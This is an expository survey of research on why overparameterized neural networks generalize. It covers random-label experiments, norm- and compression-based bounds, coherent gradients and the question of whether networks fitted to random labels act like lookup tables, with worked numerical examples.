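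When the weights start at zero, SGD converges to only one of these solutions. Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so they always remain a combination of the training inputs. In the example, they can only be multiples of (1, 2). With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, they go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The squared norms of the three solutions above are 25, 10 and 5.

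With many examples, the same reasoning leads to the system of equations behind the kernel method from the previous experiments. Of all the weights that fit the data exactly, the procedure selects those with the smallest norm, even without a penalty for large weights. Zhang and colleagues call this implicit regularization. They also point out that exact fits that do badly on new data are easy to construct, for example by also fitting random labels on the test inputs, and that these fits have a much larger norm.

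But when they changed how they prepared the images, the solution with the larger norm had the smaller test error. On MNIST, the smallest-norm solution for raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they passed the images through filters that respond to edges and textures, the norm rose to about 390 and the test error halved to 0.6%. They concluded that the norm is only a very small part of the explanation.

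This counterexample has limited force because it compares norms across different sets of features. Halving every feature in the small example changes the smallest-norm solution to (2, 4), which has twice the norm but makes the same predictions. Norms are therefore hard to compare across representations, but a small norm may still be a useful guide among solutions that use the same features. The argument about SGD does not apply directly to nonlinear networks.

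### Bounds that depend on the trained network

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, responded directly to the random-label results. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on the solution that training finds as well as on the model class. The method involves two probability distributions over the network's weights. Someone fixes P before seeing the data and chooses Q afterwards. The bound applies to a network that draws its weights at random from Q each time it answers. In a simplified form it is

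error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2(m − 1))

where m is the number of training examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q departs from P. It is small if the weights can stay near their starting values and vary widely without harming the fit. It is large if the fit requires many weights to have precise values.

Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks to tell the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. They centered P on the random starting weights and Q on the trained ones. Then they adjusted Q by gradient descent to make the bound as small as possible, allowing a little more training error in exchange for a lower divergence. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, they found:

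| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error after SGD | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test error after SGD | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error with weights drawn from Q | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error with weights drawn from Q | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on error with weights drawn from Q | 16.1% | Above 100% |
| Upper limit on VC dimension | 26 million | 26 million |

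The VC dimension is the same in both columns, but the divergence is about 39 times larger for random labels. For true labels, the simplified formula gives a bound of about 24%, and the sharper version that Dziugaite and Roy used gives 16.1%. Their bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3% across six networks trained on true labels, which had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls these the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks.

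The 16% bound on error is still far above the actual error of about 3%, and it applies to the randomized network instead of the one that SGD produced. The experiment also used an easy task and only one network trained on random labels. More importantly, the bound starts from a solution that SGD has already found. It can show that the solution will work on new data, but not why SGD found it, a question Dziugaite and Roy left open.

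Another approach measures how decisively the network separates the classes. The margin on an example is the score of its label minus the highest score of any other class. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, compared AlexNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels and found that their raw margins looked similar. This is understandable, since a network can enlarge all its margins by scaling up its scores.

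Bartlett and colleagues therefore normalized the margins by a measure of complexity based on the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. In the three-point example, the Lipschitz constant is 6 for the labels 1, 0, 1 and 2 for the labels 1, 2, 3. After normalization, the difference in AlexNet became visible, with margins clustering closer to zero for random labels than for true ones, as *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) also notes. The normalized margins settled down during training even though the weights kept growing, and weight decay had little effect on them.

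Some measures distinguish networks that fit true labels from networks that fit random ones, but this is easier than guaranteeing a low error. Dziugaite and Roy calculated the best available Rademacher bounds based on the size of the weights, and the bounds were vacuous for networks trained by SGD.

### The limits of uniform convergence

The classical bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to the error on new inputs for every function in a class at once. Bounds based on margins and norms use the trained weights to pick out a smaller class, but still prove uniform convergence over that class. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) for the finding that such bounds are typically vacuous when a model fits its training data exactly. The 2019 paper's title, *Uniform convergence may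 be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, suggests that the approach itself may be the problem, not just loose calculations.

Suppose that 10% of all examples are mislabeled at random, in both the training and test sets. Even a perfect rule would then have a test error of 10%. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so its generalization gap is at least 10 points, however much data it trains on. Its test error can still be close to the best possible, but its training error is a poor guide to it. Uniform convergence over a class of limited richness, by contrast, would make the gap shrink toward zero as the data grow.

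Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that any bound on the gap would be vacuous in this situation. A proof that the gap is at most 12 points would still be very informative. But the argument does rule out explaining such a network's performance by a gap that disappears with enough data.

Kernel machines can also fit noisy labels and still do well on new data. In *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018), Belkin, Ma and Mandal examined kernel machines that reach zero training error, and argued that classical bounds were unlikely to explain how such methods generalize. Partly noisy labels pose a harder problem than purely random ones. A network trained on purely random labels fails on new data, so a high complexity score is correct for its solution, but a model trained on partly noisy labels can do well on new data even though its solution has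 to be complex enough to fit the errors.

A 2021 review by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, explains how some linear models can fit noise and still predict well. The learned function splits into a smooth part, which makes the useful predictions, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise at individual training points and hardly affects predictions elsewhere.

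Belkin and colleagues also distinguish inductive bias from regularization, which they define as giving up some fit to the training data to get a simpler solution. Under this definition, choosing the smallest-norm exact fit is an inductive bias, not regularization, though Zhang and colleagues call it a form of regularization.

### Does a puzzle remain?

Zhang and colleagues ended their paper by saying that nobody had found a precise formal measure under which such large networks are simple. Wilson argues that suitable measures had existed for decades, and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. He thinks a model needs a very flexible class of functions and a "soft" preference for simple solutions, which disfavors complex solutions without excluding them.

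Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of order 150, trained with a penalty that doubles with each higher power of x. The polynomial fits simple patterns mainly with its low-order terms, but it can also fit pure noise. In the smaller three-point example, the only polynomial of degree 2 or less that fits the labels 1, 2, 3 is x, and the only one that fits 1, 0, 1 is x² − 4x + 4. His penalty, the sum of 2ʲ times the squared coefficient of xʲ, is 2 for the first and 52 for the second.

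Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that doesn't use a neural network. The Gaussian process fits all the altered labels, and its performance on new images declines steadily as more labels are altered. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks. This is good evidence that the behavior isn't specific to neural networks, though neural networks may behave this way for a different reason.

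For a formal measure, Wilson turns to a bound that gives each possible function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, and errors measured from 0 to 1,

error of h on new inputs ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If P gives more weight to functions with short descriptions, compressing the network gives an upper bound on ln(1/P(h)). If the compressed file is C bits long, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

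On CIFAR-10, this bound separates true from random labels. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 training labels and compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, its error on new images is at most about 24%. A network that fits 50,000 random labels can't be that small, because anyone with the network and the images could recover the labels. With ten equally likely classes, each label takes about 3.32 bits, or 166,000 bits in total. At that size the bound is about 107%, which is vacuous because error can't exceed 100%.

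The best result Wilson cites for CIFAR-10, by Lotfi and colleagues in 2022, is an upper bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of weights. He also reports that some recent bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can be more compressible. On this evidence, the claim that large networks aren't simple by any formal measure is out of date. Wilson still lists open questions about how networks learn useful features and why larger ones tend toward simpler solutions.

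Sterkenburg and colleagues, in a draft dated August 2026, argue that explanations like Wilson's leave a gap. Classical theorems connect good generalization to the simplicity of a model class. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models, and they know of no comparable theorem for individual models. They suspect that the word "simplicity", because of its association with Occam's razor, makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

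They argue in part that the simplicity of a single model depends on how someone describes it. For example, the functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet together they have infinite VC dimension. Wilson answers that switching from one programming language to another adds at most the length of a translation program, typically kilobytes, which he considers negligible next to datasets of terabytes. But his bound depends on the number of examples, not on the size of their files. In the CIFAR-10 calculation, one extra kilobyte raises the limit from about 24% to 33%, so the choice of language can matter a good deal on small datasets.

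Wilson's bound is a theorem about individual models, but it doesn't establish a general preference for simple ones, because it is equally valid for any weights P chosen in advance, including weights that favor long and convoluted descriptions. Simplicity matters only because networks trained on real data turn out to be compressible, so they get a low bound when P favors short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about compression bounds in general. The bound can certify that a particular network will do well on new photographs, but it doesn't explain why the network is compressible.

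The two sides therefore disagree more about what would count as an explanation than about the mathematics. Wilson makes a strong case against the claim that theory cannot describe these networks. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that someone still has to explain why training on real data yields compressible solutions that also fit new data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible answers. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find too general to explain much. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. A third, which they take from work by Batterman and Woodward, is that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Such an explanation might not carry over to other data. Teney and colleagues, whom they cite, found that the simplicity bias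 of standard ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

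## How learning proceeds on real and on random labels

Two training runs can reach the same training error by very different paths. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy. The network began to fit the true labels right away, but with random labels it first went through what they call a "hunting stage", in which the weights changed slowly, before fitting quickly. Only the true-label run used weight decay, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar slow start with Inception.

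Gu and Tresp repeated both runs from ten random starting points. Training followed similar paths every time with true labels, but clearly different paths with random labels. They also compared the finished networks by generating images that one network assigned strongly to a class and checking whether other networks assigned them to the same class. Networks trained on true labels agreed closely, even when their designs differed, but networks trained on random labels did not. This comparison partly measures test accuracy, since networks that classify most new images correctly must agree on most of them.

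### Easy and hard examples

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, looked for differences that appear during training. They compared real data with two kinds of noise: real images with random labels, and Gaussian noise in place of the images.

Arpit et al. (2017) reasoned that all examples should be about equally hard for a network that memorizes each one separately. To test this, they trained an MLP for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random initializations and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the network had a 50% chance of getting each example right, it would get most examples right in 40 to 60 of the 100 runs. On real data, the spread was much wider than chance would produce, and the network got many examples consistently right and many consistently wrong.

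With noise images, the spread matched what chance would produce. With real images and random labels, it was narrower than with the real labels but wider than chance would produce, which Arpit and colleagues took as a sign that the network still used some shared patterns. This is plausible, because several similar photographs will sometimes get the same label by chance, and a network can then fit them together.

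### How much the loss depends on single examples

Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly the loss later in training depends on an example the network has already trained on. For an example x and the loss Lₜ after t steps, they summed the absolute values of ∂Lₜ/∂x over the pixels of x, then averaged this sum over the training steps. They trained a network with two layers of 16 units on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits.

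The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, summarizes how unevenly the loss depends on different examples. If four examples have sensitivities of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the coefficient is 0, and if they have 0, 0, 0 and 4, it is 0.75. The coefficient was high for real digits, where the loss depended heavily on only a few examples, and lower for noise images, where the loss was sensitive to nearly all of them.

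Arpit and colleagues concluded that the network probably doesn't memorize real data, or at least not in the way it memorizes noise. But one of their own checks weakens this conclusion. When they gave each of the 1,000 examples its own class, the network had to identify every example individually, and real digits still behaved differently from noise. So the measure responds to structure in the images as well as to memorization. The comparison also used noise images, so it doesn't directly show the effect of random labels on real images.

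### Points close to a different answer

The third measure concerns the boundaries where a network's answer changes from one class to another. Arpit and colleagues call an example x critical if there is a point x′ such that

the network's answer for x′ differs from its answer for x, and no pixel differs by more than r

The critical sample ratio is the share of examples that are critical. Suppose the inputs are ten points on a line, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and r is 0.1. If the network's predicted label changes only once, at 0.5, the points at 0.45 and 0.55 are critical and the ratio is 0.2. If the label changes between every pair of neighbors, all ten points are critical and the ratio is 1.

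For images, Arpit and colleagues set r to 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. They searched for x′ by following the network's gradient and adding random noise at each step. This search can miss points, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the ratio rose during training and then leveled off for real data and for both kinds of noise, but it was higher for the noise. By this measure, the networks learned more complicated functions as training went on, and the most complicated ones when they fit noise.

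"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" also reports experiments in which between 20% and 80% of the training data in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was corrupted. With corrupted labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy became high. It then fell as the network fitted the corrupted labels, while the critical sample ratio rose sharply. So the networks learned something that worked on new images before they fitted the corrupted labels. This is the main evidence for the paper's claim that deep networks learn simple patterns before they memorize.

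On MNIST, the best held-out accuracy required a larger network when some examples were noisy than when the data was clean. Arpit and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the rest of the data. However, they found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10. Fitting time also grew more steeply with dataset size when the data contained noise.

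### What dropout changed

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is not sufficient for good generalization, because networks could fit random labels despite it. Arpit and colleagues varied the strength of several regularizers instead of testing only whether they prevented the fit. The regularizers included weight decay, random noise added to the inputs or hidden layers, and dropout at rates from 0 to 0.9. They trained a separate convolutional network for each setting, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones.

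"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" compared regularizers by training accuracy on random labels and held-out accuracy on real data. An ideal regularizer would lower accuracy on random labels without changing accuracy on real data. Dropout came closest, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images that the network gets wrong to the training data.

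Arpit and colleagues' result is compatible with the 2016 result, because dropout can slow memorization without preventing it. They describe their result mainly in terms of speed, so with longer training the network might still fit most of the random labels. But with strong dropout and a fixed amount of training, the training accuracy can be enough to tell which network had random labels.

### Why shared patterns are fitted first

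Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed an explanation based on how SGD combines examples. Each training example has its own gradient, the direction of weight change that alters its loss fastest, and SGD averages these gradients over a batch. The gradients of examples that share a pattern overlap and add up, while those of examples with nothing in common point in unrelated directions or cancel out.

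Suppose examples a and b can each be fitted in two equally good ways, one private to the example and one common to both. The sum of their gradients is then

g = g(a only) + 2 × g(common) + g(b only)

The common part is twice as strong, so the weights move mostly in the direction that helps both examples.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, analyze a linear model trained on four examples, with weights that start at zero. Each example has one private feature, which is zero in the other three, and one feature that all four share. Both features equal the label, which is 1 or −1. At every step, all four examples push the shared weight in the same direction, but only one example pushes each private weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. Training ends with a shared weight of 0.8 and private weights of 0.2, which fit all four labels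 exactly. For a new example with the label −1 and a private feature that never appeared in training, the model returns −0.8.

Private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 0 would fit the same four examples just as well, but the model would then output 0 for the new example. Gradient descent reaches that solution only when the shared feature is missing from the data.

Chatterjee and Zielinski created their "random" dataset by removing the shared feature, but changing the labels has a similar effect. Suppose the true labels are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the new labels are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The first and third examples now push the shared weight up, while the second and fourth push it down by the same amount. The shared weight therefore stays at zero, and only the private weights fit the labels. With a step size of 0.1, the errors fall to a thousandth of their starting size after 52 steps for the true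 labels and 273 for the new ones. With enough steps, the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero in both runs.

To measure this effect in real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski define coherence as

number of examples × (squared length of the average gradient) / (average squared length of the gradients)

This measure estimates how many examples benefit from a training step taken to fit one of them, counting that one. In the toy example, it is 2.5 for the true labels and 1 when the shared feature is missing. With the new labels it is 0.5, because the step for one example undoes part of the progress on others.

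Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet and measured coherence, roughly the number of examples each one helps, on 50,000 examples. It was around 20 while the loss was falling and peaked at about 40. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, coherence was only one or two. In AlexNet, however, coherence on random pixels also reached 40, though this was less than half its peak on real photographs. They attribute this to averaging over the whole network, since coherence in the first layer was still close to 1 for random pixels. That may be right, but it means that coherence over the whole network can't reliably identify a network that is memorizing.

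### Removing the pushes that only a few examples support

Intervening in training gives better evidence than measuring coherence does. If memorization depends on gradients that only one or a few examples support, removing those gradients should prevent it.

Chatterjee tested this on MNIST with various levels of label corruption. For each weight, he took the gradients of the 100 examples in a batch and clipped the most extreme values. If only one example has a nonzero gradient for a weight, ordinary SGD still moves the weight a little. Clipping reduces that gradient to the next most extreme value, which is zero, so the weight stays where it is. The weight still moves when thirty examples push it in the same direction. When he clipped at least two values at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were correct.

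Chatterjee and Zielinski used a variant that needs less computation on ImageNet after replacing half the training images with noise. They computed the average gradient for each of three groups of examples and, for every weight, used the median of the three. The network learned the real half well but not the noise, whereas with ordinary averaging it fitted both. The median method also came close to 100% training accuracy on the original ImageNet, so it didn't prevent the network from learning in general.

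The method has side effects, including unstable training at some settings. Chatterjee's direct measurements of the gradients on corrupted MNIST were less decisive, and he calls them "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". Still, the interventions are good evidence that fitting noise relies more on gradients that few examples support.

### A formula for the speed of fitting

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) derived how fast a very wide network fits any given set of labels. They studied a two-layer ReLU network with squared error and trained only its first layer, using all the examples at every step.

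The speed depends on a kernel matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs of training inputs. For inputs scaled to length 1, the entry for inputs i and j is

H(i, j) = xᵢ·xⱼ × (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π

This is 0.5 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones. An eigenvector of the matrix is a list of numbers, one per training example, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Any set of labels is a sum of components along these eigenvectors, and training shrinks each component separately. After k steps, what remains to be fitted of a component is approximately

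(1 − step size × eigenvalue)ᵏ × its original size

With a step size of 0.5 and an eigenvalue of 1, the remainder halves at every step, so 10 steps reduce it to about a thousandth. With an eigenvalue of 0.01, each step removes 0.5% of the remainder, and the same reduction takes about 1,380 steps.

The loss is the sum of the squared components. Suppose 99% of the starting loss for the true labels comes from a component with eigenvalue 1, and 1% from a component with eigenvalue 0.01. For random labels, suppose each component contributes half. After 10 steps, about 0.9% of the starting loss remains for the true labels and 45% for the random ones. After 1,380 steps, both losses are below a millionth of their starting values.

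Arora and colleagues checked this with two classes of images from MNIST and two from CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. They also constructed labels along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and training on these was even slower than on random labels, as the formula predicts.

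The same components give a bound on the loss on new examples. The bound depends on the sum of the squared components, each divided by its eigenvalue, so a component with eigenvalue 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as an equally large one with eigenvalue 1. Anyone with the training data can calculate this sum without training a network. On both datasets, the sum and the test error rose with the share of random labels.

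The theorem covers only extremely wide networks, because the width it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of examples. For 10,000 images this factor alone is 10²⁸, while the networks in the experiments had 10,000 hidden units. At the widths the theorem assumes, the kernel matrix barely changes during training, so the network keeps treating the same inputs as similar.

With the small step sizes that the theorem requires, the formula always gives a loss that falls fastest at the start and then slows down. It can't produce the hunting stage, in which training on random labels starts slowly and then speeds up. Gu and Tresp suggest that during this stage the network learns to represent different-looking images with the same label in similar ways, after which their gradients point in similar directions. That would change the similarities that the formula holds fixed.

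### What counts as simple

The claim that networks learn simple patterns first depends on what "simple" means, and these studies measure it differently. A low critical sample ratio means that few examples have a nearby input that the network classifies differently. High coherence means that examples push the weights in similar directions. In Arora and colleagues' formula, labels are easy to fit if they lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. These measures often separate real data from noise, but they may not agree on every dataset.

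Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that simplicity can't be a property of an example on its own. They cite experiments in which specially constructed starting weights made easy examples much harder to learn, although the data stayed the same. They also separated the ImageNet examples that ResNet-50 reliably learned early from those it learned late. A network trained on the late examples classified only 17% of the early ones correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other early examples. If the early examples were easy just because they lay far from the boundaries between classes, both networks should have classified them easily. The result suggests that they are easy because they share patterns that the late examples mostly lack.

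### Does the pattern always come first?

Recent experiments have reproduced the order that Arpit and colleagues found. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports separate results for mislabeled training examples, using MLPs and ten runs per setting. With 80% of the labels wrong, the networks predicted the correct label for 82.8% of the mislabeled examples after five passes through the data, and the assigned wrong label for at most 3%. After 200 passes, they had memorized at least 96% of the wrong labels at every noise level, though none of the runs on corrupted data reached 99.9% training accuracy.

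Language models can also learn a general rule before they memorize wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), the training data for addition included errors such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models answered almost all of these problems correctly (5485 in this example), although the training data never contained the correct answers. They later memorized the wrong answers.

But in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found the opposite order at the start of training. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113), with some correct labels replaced by wrong ones. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. The difference in speed was modest, but it appeared with several optimizers and was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

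The task may be part of the explanation. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so it starts with no indication that 5 is close to 6, and in such tasks networks often learn the rule only long after fitting the training set. Correct answers may therefore look as arbitrary as wrong ones at first. That would explain why the correct labels had no head start, but not why the wrong ones did. It also wouldn't explain why Liu and Lu saw a similar early order on MNIST with a three-layer network.

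Liu and Lu instead point to full-batch training, which uses all the examples at every step. They argue that mislabeled examples can then have larger individual gradients than correctly labeled ones. Chatterjee had found that a network trained on MNIST in batches of 100 fitted the correct labels first. He also reports that full-batch training gave similar generalization, but this doesn't show which labels the network fitted first. A comparison that changed only the batch size would help test Liu and Lu's explanation.

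According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods for training on unreliable labels assume that examples with a consistently small loss are probably labeled correctly. If a network fits the wrong labels first, a method that selects examples by their loss very early in training could keep mislabeled examples.

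## Whether a network fitted to random labels is a lookup table

The evidence only partly supports describing a network fitted to random labels as a lookup table. The description seems natural because random labels have no pattern to learn. In a lookup table, adding an entry doesn't make the others easier to store, and no entry helps label a new image.

### Twenty networks, one set of random labels

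Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, all with the same random labels. Only the starting weights differed. They trained another 20 networks on the true labels and 20 on images made of random pixels.

They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each network gives an image ten probabilities, one per class. The entropy H of these probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all ten have equal shares. For 20 networks,

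disagreement = H(average of the 20 sets of probabilities) − average of the 20 entropies

Attri and Guth scale this measure so that its maximum is 10. Suppose ten networks assign an image a probability of 1 for "cat" and ten assign it a probability of 1 for "dog". Their average prediction is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 3.01. Each network's entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 3.01. If all 20 networks instead assign 0.5 to each class, the average and every network have an entropy of 3.01, so the disagreement is 0. The measure therefore doesn't count shared uncertainty as disagreement.

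With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks diverged for a while on the training images and then agreed almost perfectly. They had to agree by the end, because a loss near zero requires each network to put nearly all its probability on the assigned label. But on test images, they disagreed more and more as each network grew more confident, and their accuracy stayed near chance. This disagreement was even stronger with random pixels.

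This matches an earlier result by Gu and Tresp, which they summarized as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Adding weight decay or data augmentation did not make their random-label networks more alike.

As in that comparison, part of the contrast reflects test accuracy. But networks at chance level don't have to disagree. Twenty nearest-neighbor classifiers with the same training set and distance measure would give identical answers, about 90% of them wrong. So the networks can't all be copying the label of the closest training image under one shared distance measure, though each could be using its own.

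The disagreement between networks on new inputs fits the lookup-table description. The stored pairs don't determine the outputs for those inputs, so the outputs depend on the starting weights. However, a lookup table could return no match for a new input, whereas these networks give confident answers.

Attri and Guth cite Jiang and colleagues (2022), who found that disagreement between independently trained networks closely tracks their error on new data. They also cite Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), who found correspondences between the distributions of a network's outputs on training and test data. If random-label networks chose among the ten classes independently and evenly, any two would disagree on 90% of new images and each would be wrong on 90%, so disagreement would match error here too. But the nearest-neighbor classifiers above never disagree and are still wrong 90% of the time, so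 disagreement doesn't always match error.

It is less clear whether the networks' choices are fully independent. Attri and Guth report, from experiments they don't show, that the predicted label for a test image is evenly distributed across different starting weights. They also compare the measured disagreement with the amount expected from 20 networks choosing independently. This reference value is about 8.9 for fully confident networks, because 20 random choices rarely split evenly over ten classes. Disagreement among the random-pixel networks followed the reference closely, but disagreement among the random-label networks stayed below it. The gap may come from simplifications in the reference, which assumes equal confidence, or from a slight tendency the networks share when the images are real photographs. Given this gap, Attri and Guth's suggestion that networks use no inductive bias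 when they memorize arbitrary labels seems too strong.

### Whether each label is stored separately

If a network stored each pair independently, the number of times it had to see an image before memorizing its label shouldn't depend on how many other images were in the training set. Attri and Guth tested this with training sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and counted the passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy. With a fixed batch size of 108, a simple formula described the results well:

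passes = a + b/n

where n is the number of training images. The value of b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three kinds of data, while a differed. With b set to 75,000, the formula gives:

| Data | a | Passes, n = 3,125 | Passes, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

With 3,125 randomly labeled images, b/n is 24, which gives 34.7 + 24 = 58.7 passes. With 50,000, b/n is 1.5, which gives 36.2 passes. The larger training set therefore needed fewer passes, even though the extra images carried no information about the other images' labels. This would be unsurprising with true labels, because every extra image helps the network learn the rule.

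Attri and Guth conclude that networks don't memorize arbitrary pairs completely independently. They don't identify the mechanism, but counting weight updates instead of passes suggests a fairly simple one. With 108 images per update, the formula for random labels gives about 700 updates plus 0.32 per image. The 700 updates come from b, which is nearly the same for all three kinds of data. They could be a start-up phase that every run needs, which takes 24 passes through a small training set and 1.5 through a large one. After that, each image would add the same number of updates, as it would if the network stored each one separately.

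A second set of runs is compatible with this explanation. Attri and Guth increased the batch size and the learning rate in proportion to the training set, so the number of updates per pass stayed about the same but each update was larger. The networks still fitted random labels in fewer passes on larger training sets, as expected if larger updates complete the start-up phase sooner. But nobody has tested the explanation, and the evidence is limited because each setting had only one run. Attri and Guth also describe the formula as a compact summary, not a general law.

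Even if the explanation is right, the network differs from a literal table, which stores an entry the first time it sees it. The images also have to share the network's weights. Attri and Guth found that the width needed to memorize random labels grew roughly as the number of training images to the power 0.4, so a training set 16 times as large needed a network about three times as wide. Such a network has roughly nine times as many weights, whereas a table would need 16 times as many entries. Attri and Guth stopped every run after 100 passes, so longer training might have allowed narrower networks.

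### A conflict with earlier timing results

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that networks needed more passes through larger training sets to reach 100% training accuracy, especially when the sets contained noise. They expected this because a meaningful new example may only confirm what the network has already learned, while a noise example is one more thing to memorize.

This experiment replaced some of the images with Gaussian noise, so it is closest to Attri and Guth's random-pixel experiment, not their random-label one. Their random-pixel result depends on the training settings. When batch size and learning rate grew with the training set, larger sets no longer had an advantage, and networks trained on 12,500 or more random-pixel images did not memorize them all within 100 passes. Some of these runs were unstable.

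The two studies also counted passes to different accuracy thresholds, which can matter. Suppose the number of images that a network still gets wrong halves with every pass. It reaches 95% accuracy after about 4.3 passes, whatever the size of the training set, but getting down to one wrong image takes about 11.6 passes with 3,125 images and 15.6 with 50,000. The different thresholds can't be the whole explanation, though, because Attri and Guth also found that networks needed fewer passes to reach 100% accuracy on larger sets of randomly labeled images.

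The networks were also different. Arpit and colleagues appear to have used a fully connected network with 4,096 units per layer, while Attri and Guth used a convolutional network and set its starting weights and step sizes by a method designed for comparing networks of different widths. An experiment that changed these factors one at a time could settle which one reverses the trend. For now, it isn't safe to generalize about whether arbitrary examples help or hinder each other.

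### Random labels can prepare a network for other images

A lookup table filled with one set of images should be useless for learning another. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether the same is true of networks. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 images. In one setup, the pretrained network learned the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random.

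Pretraining might speed up the second round of training just by making the weights larger. Cross-entropy loss tends to increase their size, which can have the same effect as changing the learning rate. To test this, Maennel and colleagues scaled the pretrained weights back to their original norm before continuing. The pretrained networks still learned faster, so larger weights can't be the only cause.

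Their explanation begins with the first layer. Each unit there multiplies the pixels of a small patch by a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of possible patches. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, so patches differ more in overall brightness than in fine checkered patterns. The principal components of the data are its main directions of variation, ordered by how much the data vary along each.

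Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the first-layer weights with those of the data if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero and the starting weights favor no direction. The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose each input has two uncorrelated numbers, and the first varies more than the second. Flipping the sign of the second number in every input leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The labels are still random, and the starting weights still favor no direction. So the distribution of trained weights must stay the same when the second weight changes sign, which is possible only if the two weights are uncorrelated. The weights therefore have the same principal components as the data.

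The alignment result is weaker than it may seem, because weights that spread equally in every direction already count as aligned under the paper's definition. Training makes the spread unequal. In the experiments, the weights spread more along directions in which the data vary more, up to a point, and then less along the directions with the most variation. The theorem doesn't predict this pattern. It also assumes Gaussian data, which photographs are not, but Maennel and colleagues measured close alignment on CIFAR-10 with both random and real labels.

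One experiment tested whether alignment causes the faster learning by replacing the pretrained first-layer weights of a small network with random ones drawn with the same covariance, meaning the same spread along the same directions. The new weights gave almost all of the same gain. They could hardly contain a record of individual images, so the benefit must come from general statistics of the photographs.

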